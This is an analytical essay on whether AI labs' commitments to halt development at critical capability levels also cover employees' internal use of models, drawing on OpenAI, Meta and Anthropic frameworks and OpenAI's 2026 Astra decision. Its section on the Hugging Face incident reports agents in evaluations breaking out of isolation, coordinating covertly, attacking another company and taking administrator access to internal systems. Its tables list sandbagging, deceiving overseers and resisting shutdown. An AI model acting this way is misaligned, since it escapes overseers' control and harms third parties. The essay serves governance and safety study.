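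Karnofsky also thought a company was likely to reach the point of stopping before it could persuade anyone else that the danger was real. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that one of its models posed little risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that stopped then would appear to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

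Karnofsky thought public safety goals could help. He credited Anthropic's framework with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because staff across the company knew that leadership had publicly promised this. He considered that goal ambitious but achievable. But he thought Anthropic could not protect a model's weights from the best-resourced governments in the time it expected to have unless it paused or slowed down drastically. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but did not think anyone could describe those circumstances well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

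A halt can also interrupt safety research directly, because researchers need to run a model to study it. When OpenAI moved its paused Astra work to more secure systems in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, which suggests that some of that work had stopped too. A halt on all internal use would do more harm. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a company that barred all its employees from using its best model might also lose its best means of defence.

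Anthropic now promises regular Risk Reports, which can cover internal models, and publishes a list of safety goals. One goal is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt internal usage policies that not even a company's CEO could easily circumvent, though it does not promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally. Someone can therefore reject a promise to stop development and still support strict limits on internal use.

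In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give a more divided assessment. They accept that competition makes it hard for one company to stop, but they think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and a report admitting that the risk was too high would not have the same effect. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome the new reports on internal models.

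### The questions in dispute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies' frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability", and that outsiders have made few assessments of whether companies follow them. The four views differ mainly on these questions:

- Scope: does "further development" include employees using a model after training has ended? OpenAI's stated concerns about Critical models suggest that it should, but Kwon and Casper's definitions separate the two activities.
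- Timing: does a company reach the threshold before its staff start using the model in risky ways? If they have already used it for months, even a broad halt may come too late.
- Conduct under pressure: will a company stop when stopping is expensive, and what will it stop? In February 2026, Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Astra tested that prediction six months later.
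- Enforcement: who can reinterpret the promise or end a halt, and can anyone outside the company make it keep its word? Stein-Perlman expects the leadership to get its way, while Karnofsky thinks public goals can influence a company even if nobody can enforce them.

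## Does "further development" include staff using a finished model?

Meta defined "development" in an appendix to version 1.1 of its framework as "training, fine-tuning, and evaluating" models before deployment or release, and it kept this definition in 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses the word throughout, including in the instruction to "halt further development" at Critical, but doesn't define it. That framework replaced the 2023 version, which had a footnote about activities "to enhance the technology". Outside summaries don't help much either, since METR uses the companies' own terms and describes such promises as commitments to "halt model development".

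"Development" has two main meanings here. In the narrow sense, it means changing a model's weights, so a halt stops only training. In the broad sense, it covers everything a company does with a model before releasing it, so a halt also stops employees from using it.

Suppose a company is partway through an RL run when it formally decides that the latest checkpoint is Critical in cybersecurity. It has not yet specified the safeguards that would let it continue, and its engineers are already using the checkpoint to write code. On the narrow reading of "further development", the company must stop the run, but the engineers can keep using the checkpoint, which is now in effect a finished model. On the broad reading, the engineers must also stop using it.

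Neither reading works if the company takes it literally. Under the narrow reading, where development means only training, the company could respond to Tuesday's decision by building better hacking tools around the checkpoint. Such changes can make a model more dangerous without touching its weights. In OpenAI's hypothetical cybersecurity case from 2023, a better way of prompting changed the forecast to critical. The broad reading would prevent the company from running the model to find out whether its safeguards work. In one test that OpenAI suggests for High models, specialists train a deliberately hostile agent and check whether the monitoring system catches it.

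It makes more sense to define development by its purpose, as work intended to make a model more capable or to prepare it for release. This definition fits OpenAI's 2023 footnote and would include building tools around the checkpoint. It would not include an engineer using the checkpoint to fix the company's billing system, unless something else in the text covers that use.

### The evidence in OpenAI's wording

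OpenAI has used "development" for more than training. In another of its hypothetical cases from 2023, it described a model that "has just been trained" and then mentioned "the rest of the development process" before deployment. In the cybersecurity case, it stopped the "training and development" of a model, which suggests the two are not quite the same. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". If development is what happens before external deployment, it seems to include the weeks or months when only employees use the model.

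This argument would be stronger if OpenAI had divided a model's life into just those two parts. But in 2025 it also described staff use as a kind of deployment, writing about agents "deployed only internally" and "large-scale internal deployment". Its 2023 definitions had left ordinary staff use outside both deployment and development.

The framework's coverage of significant internal agents therefore supports the broad reading less than it first appears to. It shows that OpenAI wanted its rules to apply to some systems that never leave the company, but also that OpenAI thought of those systems as already deployed. A system can also be covered by the framework without being subject to every rule in it.

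The rule on large-scale internal deployment, which applies to models that are High in cybersecurity, is evidence that "further development" does not include staff use. OpenAI named internal deployment in that rule, but did not write "halt further development and internal deployment" for Critical models. OpenAI may have considered a halt so drastic that it saw no need to list what it included, but the title of section 4.4 makes that less likely.

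The title names internal use and further development separately. This is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted to restrict employees' use of Critical models, but also that the halt clause doesn't restrict it. If further development already included internal use, OpenAI would have had no reason to mention both, and the main table requires OpenAI to halt only further development.

OpenAI made the same distinction a year later. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on its legal duties, the company may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This wording is clearer than section 4.4 because it treats internal use as something that OpenAI approves. The framework's highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word, so both documents would apply to a model like the checkpoint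 in the example. However, the framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that someone or something gets around the company's oversight.

OpenAI's later statements also separate developing a model from using it internally. In August 2026, OpenAI listed internal deployments and frontier RL runs separately among the work it had been monitoring closely. In November, it defined internal deployment as employees using models "for practical work". These statements are weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in April 2025, but they are consistent with what it wrote then.

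The November definition also makes the boundary harder to draw, because OpenAI included some use of models in its research stage, as long as it takes place in a sandbox. A researcher who asks the checkpoint to analyse an experiment inside a sandbox could therefore still be doing research, while an engineer who asks it to edit the company's live code is using a deployed model. Both use the same weights, so the distinction depends on what the person is doing and which systems the model can access.

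Even apart from the halt clause, the 2025 framework might restrict the engineers. OpenAI promised that covered systems at the High level must have sufficient safeguards "before they are deployed", and a Critical model would normally meet the description of High as well. If "deployed" includes internal deployment, as it does in the passage about agents, the engineers should not use the checkpoint until OpenAI has put those safeguards in place.

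The main table weakens this argument, because its only rule on safeguards for staff use covers large-scale internal deployment. Specific rules usually take priority over general ones. If that is true here, a small team could use the checkpoint without safeguards against misuse or misalignment. OpenAI did not explain how the general promise applies alongside the table.

On balance, OpenAI's wording best supports the reading based on purpose, in which the halt covers training and other work to improve the model, but not employees using it for other purposes. OpenAI probably also meant staff use of a Critical model to wait for better safeguards, since the title would otherwise make little sense. But it stated this only in the title and never set out a rule that employees could follow.

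### The evidence in Meta's wording

Under Meta's definitions, development ends at "deployment or release", and in the same appendix Meta counted giving access to a model "internally" as a type of release. Once Meta's engineers are using a model for their work, Meta has therefore released it, and a promise to stop development does not cover that use.

These definitions assume that deployment follows development, but the two can overlap. In the example, the engineers started using the checkpoint while the RL run was still going. Taken literally, Meta's definition would not count the rest of the run as development, because it came after internal deployment began. A company could then avoid the halt clause by giving employees early access. Meta surely did not intend this, but the definition leaves unclear how to classify training that continues after staff start using a model.

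Meta's 2025 limit on access is further evidence that stopping development did not mean stopping use. If the halt had already ended all use, Meta would have had little reason to limit access to a small number of experts. Those experts would have needed access to investigate mitigations, but Meta did not restrict them to that work.

OpenAI's security controls for High models come slightly closer to limiting what staff may use a model for. They restrict access according to employees' "job functions, need-to-know, and operational requirements". This might exclude an engineer who merely found the checkpoint convenient, but probably not one whose job was to write software with AI. The framework has no separate list of controls for Critical models.

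The instruction in Meta's table for models at the high level, "Do not release", would also ban internal use under the definition of release in the appendix. But elsewhere in version 1.1, Meta wrote that it would not release such a model "externally", and described how it would test models it did not plan to release outside the company. This suggests that the instruction covered only external release.

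In 2026, Meta described its framework as covering risks from "the development, deployment, and use" of its most advanced models, whereas version 1.1 had mentioned only development and release. The framework requires validated mitigations before deployment, which could keep staff from using a critical model, but that restriction comes from its deployment rules, not from the promise about development. Meta may not have intended the restriction to be absolute, since it expects its public safety reports to include evidence from earlier internal deployments and from others "with fewer mitigations applied".

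### One checkpoint and eight kinds of work

On the Tuesday in the example, the company is using the checkpoint for several things besides coding. The table shows which of these uses would have to stop on each reading, and what OpenAI's and Meta's clauses seem to require. The table applies if both companies would rate the checkpoint critical and neither has the safeguards it needs to resume development.

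| Work with the checkpoint | Narrow reading | Broad reading | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More RL | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Fine-tuning | Stops | Stops | Stops, apparently even if the aim is safety | Stops, unless the aim is to reduce the risk |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Continues | Stops | Unclear | Unclear |
| Capability testing | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues, although Meta defines it as development |
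| Safety research | Continues unless it changes the weights | Stops | Continues unless it changes the weights | Continues if it is a search for mitigations |
| Staff coding | Continues | Stops | Continues; needs safeguards against misalignment if it is large-scale | 2025: continues for a few experts. 2026: may need validated safeguards first |
| Autonomous research agents | Continue | Stop | As for staff coding, but stop if they are improving the checkpoint | As for staff coding, but stop if they are training the checkpoint |
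| Generating training data for a successor | Continues | Stops | Probably continues | Probably continues, under the same limits as staff coding |

More RL is the only activity with the same clear answer in every column. Even fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, is hard to classify. Meta listed it both as part of development and as a technique for making models safer. In 2025, Meta's staff were supposed to reduce the risk as far as possible during a halt, and they could hardly do that if fine-tuning was always forbidden.

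Testing creates the same conflict. Meta's definition of development includes evaluating a model, so a halt taken literally would end testing. But Meta told its staff to repeat their assessments during the halt if they found further barriers to a catastrophe. Meta probably meant to stop only work that made a model more capable, and its definition of development was probably broader than the work it promised to halt. OpenAI avoids this problem because it doesn't define development, and its advisory group may ask for deeper tests of a model that seems to be at or near Critical.

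Safety research can involve further development as well as use: studying how the checkpoint behaves leaves it unchanged, but retraining it to be more honest changes its weights. OpenAI's 2023 clause had an exemption for safety work that would have allowed this retraining, but the 2025 clause does not. Yet the company might need the retrained version before it can safely resume development.

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It doesn't change the checkpoint's weights, so on the narrow reading it isn't further development of the checkpoint. But it may pass on some of the checkpoint's dangerous abilities to a model that is cheaper to run and easier to copy. OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled from one that was below High. The checkpoint is well above High, so the smaller model would not get this exemption. OpenAI would therefore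 have to assess the new model, but this rule doesn't specify whether the company may make it.

For autonomous agents, the answer depends on the assignment. Agents that look for ways to improve the checkpoint's own training are helping to develop it, even if they never modify its weights. If the company assigned the same agents experiments for an unrelated speech model, they would be doing ordinary staff work faster. A manager could move them between the two projects in minutes, so a halt based on purpose works only if the company tracks what its agents are working on, and neither company's clause requires such tracking.

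### When a Critical model helps build another one

In the last row of the table, it is unclear which model the company has to stop developing. Suppose it ends the RL run and then has the checkpoint write a million practice problems, with worked solutions, to train a new model. If the halt applies to the checkpoint, this work can go ahead, because the company is running the checkpoint without developing it further. If the halt applies to the new model, the company has to stop developing something that may have no dangerous abilities yet. The halt may also cover neither activity.

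OpenAI's 2023 wording was more specific about this than its current wording is. In its hypothetical cybersecurity case, OpenAI stopped work on "that model", meaning the one it expected to become critical. In its general rule, it also promised to concentrate "as a company" on the safety problem and to continue "capabilities-enhancing development" only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. That sentence did not mention a particular model, so it might have covered the successor too.

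In 2025, OpenAI wrote only "halt further development", without saying what it would stop developing. The same row of the table describes what "the model" can do, so the natural interpretation is that OpenAI must stop developing that model. The phrase could also mean that OpenAI must stop developing all its models, but it would probably have spelled out such a large promise.

For cybersecurity, halting only the Critical model makes some sense, because the danger comes from what that model can do. The same approach fails for AI self-improvement, where a model can reach Critical by speeding up the production of new models for several months. Its own training may have ended long before then, and halting its further development would not change the process that made it Critical.

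The threshold's purpose therefore supports a wider halt than the grammar does. OpenAI could achieve that purpose by stopping work on the successor or by barring the Critical model from contributing to it. The second option would restrict internal use, whatever OpenAI called it. But in the text, OpenAI doesn't specify which option it would choose or commit to either.

The successor might still come under the framework, because Section 4.4 also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. A model trained on the output of a Critical one would be an obvious candidate. If OpenAI made that forecast, the successor would need additional safeguards during development, but not a halt, since the table does not mention forecasts. The Safety Advisory Group would decide if it were unclear whether the framework covered the new model.

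Meta's wording more clearly excludes the successor. In 2025, Meta promised not to "further develop the model" that had reached the critical level, and it assessed each model separately. It also promised to study the possible dangers in advance if it expected a new model to go well beyond the existing frontier, so the successor would still have been scrutinized. But Meta could have continued developing the successor until that model reached the critical level too.

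A model whose only unusual ability was speeding up AI research would not have reached that level under version 1.1. The catastrophes on Meta's list involved cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and Meta mentioned automated AI research only as something that might make a model easier to enhance. Meta added loss of control to the list in 2026, but its promise still concerns the development of the model it has rated. The older limit on access would not have prevented the checkpoint from writing practice problems either, because it takes only one or two experts to start a job like that.

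## Does the threshold come before the risky internal use?

A company's promise to halt takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold, however broadly the company interprets "development". That may happen before or after engineers and agents use the model in dangerous ways, depending on how high the company sets the threshold, which dangers the threshold covers, and how early the company tests for them.

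### What a model has to be able to do

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. The second is that, once connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human help. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats.

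This threshold has little to do with the daily work of the several hundred engineers in the earlier example, because crossing it doesn't make a model a more dangerous coding assistant. The danger is that an insider misuses the model or someone steals it. A thief could do great harm even with a model that is only High, which OpenAI is still allowed to develop.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is more relevant to internal use. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A model reaches the High threshold if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or if it can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Both thresholds are based on how well a model can break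 into systems, so neither covers an agent that does damage with permissions an engineer has given it.

Meta's 2025 test was harder to meet in another way, because it required that a model "uniquely enable" a cyber, chemical or biological catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy feared that if two companies had models with the same ability, neither would count as unique. If so, the threshold gets harder to reach as competitors catch up, even though the danger inside each company stays the same.

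OpenAI's comparison does not shift in this way. When OpenAI chooses which dangers to track, it asks whether someone could cause the harm without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those available in 2021, so a competitor's frontier model doesn't count as an existing tool. OpenAI may still adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor, but its description of a Critical model stays the same.

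### Harms with no threshold

OpenAI tracks a danger, and sets thresholds for it, only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts some other dangers in "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Several ways an unreleased model could cause harm fall into these research categories or into no category at all.

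| Harm from internal use | Nearest category in OpenAI's framework | Response that OpenAI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| A model pursues a harmful plan for a long time without direction | Long-range autonomy (research) | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| A model deceives its overseers or plants flaws in safeguards | Undermining safeguards (research) | Safeguards that withstand this behaviour, under the same condition |
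| A model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown | Autonomous replication and adaptation (research) | Turning this into a tracked category |
| A model hides its abilities during tests | Sandbagging (research) | Better testing, or a cautious upper estimate of its abilities |
| A model makes research two or three times faster | AI self-improvement (tracked) | Security controls, if the model reaches High |
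| A company's leaders use a model to gain power over others | None | None |

None of these responses would halt development. Two apply only if the model has reached High or Critical in some other capability, so a deceptive model with modest skills in hacking and biology would not trigger them. For self-replication, OpenAI would first have to create a tracked category and write a threshold. It explained that it had not yet worked out the dangers of self-replication and long-range autonomy well enough to treat them like the others.

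That objection is reasonable if the threshold is badly written, since a company can't test for an ability it can't describe. But an agent may be able to sabotage a training run before researchers agree on how to measure sabotage. Meta's framework had the same gap until 2026, when the company added loss of control. The addition at least gives Meta a basis for rating a model capable of sabotage as critical.

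### How much progress passes before the self-improvement threshold

The threshold for AI self-improvement depends most directly on internal use. OpenAI sets two alternative conditions for it, which it calls the "leading" and "lagging" indicators. The lagging indicator is met when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace that is sustainable "for several months". OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. At the 2024 pace, that step would take 20 weeks.

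Six months at five times the old pace brings as much progress as 30 months at the old pace. If "several months" means three, the equivalent is 15 months.

| Pace before the halt | Progress at the 2024 pace | Steps as large as o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five times for three months | 15 months | About 3 |
| Five times for six months | 30 months | 6 or 7 |
| Five times for three months, then ten times for three | 45 months | Almost 10 |
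| A steady rise from one to five times over six months, then five times for six | 48 months | About 10 |
| Twice for six months, for comparison | 12 months | 2 or 3 |

The second row assumes research jumps to five times its old pace overnight and then gets no faster. In the fourth row, the six months of acceleration add another year and a half. All these figures assume OpenAI waits for the months to pass, but it could judge after a few weeks that the pace is sustainable.

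*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong forum post from 2 May 2026, bases its criticism mainly on this calculation. It also assumes six months at a constant fivefold pace, but its result of roughly three years is slightly too high. According to the post, Anthropic used a threshold of twice the normal pace.

A model speeds up research only when researchers or their agents use it, so during the months of faster research, OpenAI would be using its models in the way the threshold is supposed to guard against. A halt at the end of those months could prevent further acceleration, but OpenAI would already have the models that the acceleration produced.

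OpenAI meant the leading indicator to give an earlier warning. A model meets it if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", with no waiting period, so in principle OpenAI could halt on the day it recognised such a model. The LessWrong post dismisses this indicator because a model that outperforms the best human researchers is already too advanced for an early warning. This goes a little too far, since a halt on the first day would still avoid the months in the table. But thousands of merely competent agents might speed up research fivefold without any of them being a superhuman scientist, and then only the lagging indicator would apply.

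Both indicators are hard to measure. The post notes that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or describe a test for a superhuman researcher. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch of how fast the algorithms for initial training become more efficient, which ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If one of the best-measured trends is uncertain by a factor of three, OpenAI could have trouble showing that research had become five times faster. It would also have to show that the model, rather than extra chips or staff, caused the change.

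The post proposes a halt when a model's "time horizon", as measured by METR, reaches two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Two months is the post's estimate of how long a good researcher takes to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. An independent body would measure the time horizon. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI listed no outside evaluators when it released GPT-5.5. A two-month threshold is easier to check than "superhuman", but the evaluators would need tasks that take people months.

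No commenter on the post defended OpenAI's threshold. One wanted AI companies to stop immediately, because each new model would make a later pause harder. Someone replied that this would be ideal, but that a future red line was more politically acceptable.

OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will become Critical. Both provisions make the calculation less alarming. However, they depend on OpenAI making the forecast, and the halt still applies only once a model reaches the Critical threshold.

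### When OpenAI tests its models

A threshold can't protect anyone until the company checks whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI requires every model its framework covers to undergo automated tests before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group may then request deeper tests, which can include attacks by human experts or studies by outside laboratories.

OpenAI has more freedom over when to test a model during development. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will "select an appropriate checkpoint" to test, but it sets no interval between tests. In 2023, it planned to test again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, a rule that applied even if nobody was worried.

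The requirement to test before deployment also applies to significant internal agents, but only if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". If the engineers in the example receive a slightly better checkpoint every week, OpenAI could decide each time that the improvement is too small to require new tests. After ten weeks, the engineers might be using a much more capable model than the last one OpenAI tested.

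Tests can also miss abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or tools may later reveal more. Staff could therefore be using a model that has crossed a threshold even though its test results fell short of it.

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model shows how quickly such a judgement can change. On 6 August 2026, after evaluations "over the past few days" and assessments by experts, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. It announced 26 days later, on 1 September, that the model met the threshold. By then, according to OpenAI, experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

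OpenAI was already running Astra before 6 August. Its pause on some internal activities with the model implies that they were already under way. OpenAI also extended monitoring to "all agentic applications of Astra, including training and evaluation". The word "including" suggests other applications, but doesn't prove that employees were using the model for ordinary work. In its announcements, OpenAI doesn't say when staff first had access, how many had it, or what tasks they gave the model.

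Other evidence makes early use plausible but doesn't settle the question. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents before July, so such use was common. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on OpenAI's description of its own research, says engineering with agents "really took off" there in 2026. Neither source mentions staff using Astra before August. A related model was certainly running in July, during the most serious incident OpenAI has reported.

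### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from each other. While looking for ways to pass the test, they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

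Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days without payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they described. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI had confirmed their figures.

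The agents ran commands on 41 production workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). They also obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical at the time of the attack. Its first Critical model, Astra, received that rating in September and was not involved. The attack came mainly from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, also took part. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model, and only a few of its staff used it.

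Although the group of users was small, the experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. A limit on how many experts may use a dangerous model, like the one Meta promised in 2025, would not have capped the number of agents.

The attack happened during testing, so it isn't direct evidence about engineers using a model for their work. In this case, testing may have been more dangerous than that use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations. In later simulations, the models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given ChatGPT's setup and instructions.

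Still, the incident shows that a model can cause serious harm inside and outside a company before the company rates any model Critical. Testing earlier doesn't easily solve this problem, because to find out whether a model is Critical in cybersecurity, the company has to let it attempt difficult attacks, often with safeguards switched off. Some of the risk therefore comes before the company rates the model, however promptly it does so.

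Another difficulty is that OpenAI rates individual models, and a test of one agent could underestimate what a large group of the same agents might do. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI tests models with the best available supporting software, but this setup may not include hundreds of agents that have found an unauthorised way to cooperate.

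OpenAI also had warnings unrelated to a capability threshold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the cyber evaluations, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

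These were signs of the agents' behaviour, but a halt clause depends on a formal judgement about a model's capabilities. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. If such a rule had been in force and followed, it could have stopped the agents in May or June without anyone having to decide whether a model was Critical.

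In a second episode, on 19 July, agents based on another internal model gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, but OpenAI says it was a distinct model with different later training. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity that day and on 20 July connected it to the Hugging Face attack. Eighteen days after the second episode, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical.

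OpenAI anticipated part of this danger in its April 2025 framework. It warned that a model that could get around sandboxes and monitoring and act autonomously for long periods might compromise OpenAI's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". For this reason, OpenAI placed a requirement on large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the High level in cybersecurity, but it didn't make the ability to get around sandboxes and monitoring a reason to halt.

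### Would lower thresholds cause needless halts?

One proposed solution is to lower the thresholds so that a halt comes earlier. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to that proposal directly, but its framework suggests a partial reply. OpenAI deliberately set "a high bar" for severe harm so that the worst risks would get the most attention. It wants the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing those risks, and it has other protections for lesser harms. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack was a failure of ordinary security that the Critical threshold was never meant to catch.

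Halts are also expensive. OpenAI reported that its response to the incident, which included pausing some training, brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expects customers to wait longer for new agents as a result. Even without a halt, Constantin reports, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. If a low threshold stopped development of a model that turned out to be safe, the company would have borne the cost and delay for no safety benefit, and staff might take the next alarm less seriously.

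Measurement error makes false alarms more likely at lower thresholds. If a fivefold speed-up might be within the margin of error, as the LessWrong post argues, a twofold one would be even harder to distinguish from noise. For example, Anthropic estimated that its staff became four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Someone who mistook that figure for the speed-up in research as a whole would conclude that Anthropic had passed a twofold threshold, when the real speed-up could be much smaller. The post's criticism that the threshold is unmeasurable therefore weakens its case for a lower one, unless OpenAI also changes what it measures.

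Lower thresholds would also expose the people who assess risk to the pressure that Karnofsky described more often, and with weaker evidence of danger.

This reply is convincing about halts but much less convincing about other measures. A company could require monitoring, isolation or a safety review at a lower threshold and let development continue. The review that OpenAI now requires before internal deployment depends on how the company plans to use the model, so it can happen before the model reaches the Critical threshold.

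A lower threshold for a halt might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. OpenAI's clause, on its most plausible reading, allows capability testing to continue while further development stops. OpenAI could therefore have halted the research model's training in June and still run the July evaluation with the same weak isolation.

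## What OpenAI stopped when Astra reached the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its halt clause to a model for the first time. It paused some work on Astra but continued other work, and released the model two days after announcing that it had reached the Critical level.

### From the Hugging Face incident to Astra's release

OpenAI slowed down before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, it paused some inference (running a model without training it further). OpenAI says the pause applied to runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It "fairly quickly" restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

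OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It didn't give the dates, but on 18 August it described the pause as already done. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. That same week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

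When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI said it was taking these steps so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". The halt clause also refers to "further development", but here OpenAI meant work it intended to continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also told the US government it planned to delay Astra's release.

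By 18 August, many Astra workloads and OpenAI's largest planned RL run were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on products for customers also continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It later said the larger runs it had held back were for "future versions of Astra", so they would not have changed the version it was about to release.

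OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, after collecting more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Also on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Astra's training was complete, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*.

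OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first. The table shows what OpenAI had stopped and what it had continued up to the formal decision.

| Date in 2026 | Stopped or on hold | Continued or restarted | Missing from OpenAI's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and early August | Some inference with code or internet-capable tools; RL on models meant for deployment, for two weeks | A restricted way to run code | The dates of the two-week pause and a full list of the models affected |
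| 7 August | Astra activities that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra activities that met them | Which activities stopped, and how many |
| 18 August | The largest planned RL run; a "significant number" of Astra and other cyber workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations, including some with Astra | The proportion of Astra work on hold |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental training runs | The large RL run | Who approved the restart |
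| 1 September | No new halt | Work on future versions of Astra | Whether OpenAI considered a halt after the formal decision |

### Employees kept using Astra, with restrictions

OpenAI's August posts did not make clear whether employees were using Astra for ordinary work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the release, partly answers this. Its section on internal deployment describes "an initial period of restricted deployment" before Astra models became more widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI also says there that deploying Astra internally shaped the safeguards it built for customers. Employees were therefore using Astra before 3 September, probably for work much like that of the several hundred engineers in the earlier example.

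In that section, OpenAI gives no dates for the restricted period and doesn't say how many people had access. It lists the period among the measures it took after the Hugging Face incident and after finding that Astra might be Critical. If the list is chronological, OpenAI was giving employees more access to Astra at about the time it was working out how dangerous the model was.

Whether a task could continue depended mainly on where the model was running. An engineer whose Astra agent worked in an isolated, monitored environment could apparently carry on. If the agent had open network access, the engineer would have had to wait until OpenAI moved the work to a safer system. OpenAI applied the same security requirements to training runs and stopped neither training nor internal use completely, so in practice it largely avoided the question of what counts as "development".

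The monitoring rule was slightly narrower. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, even outside training and evaluation. The rule would not have covered an employee who typed questions to the model without giving it tools, although the security requirements for Astra workloads could still apply.

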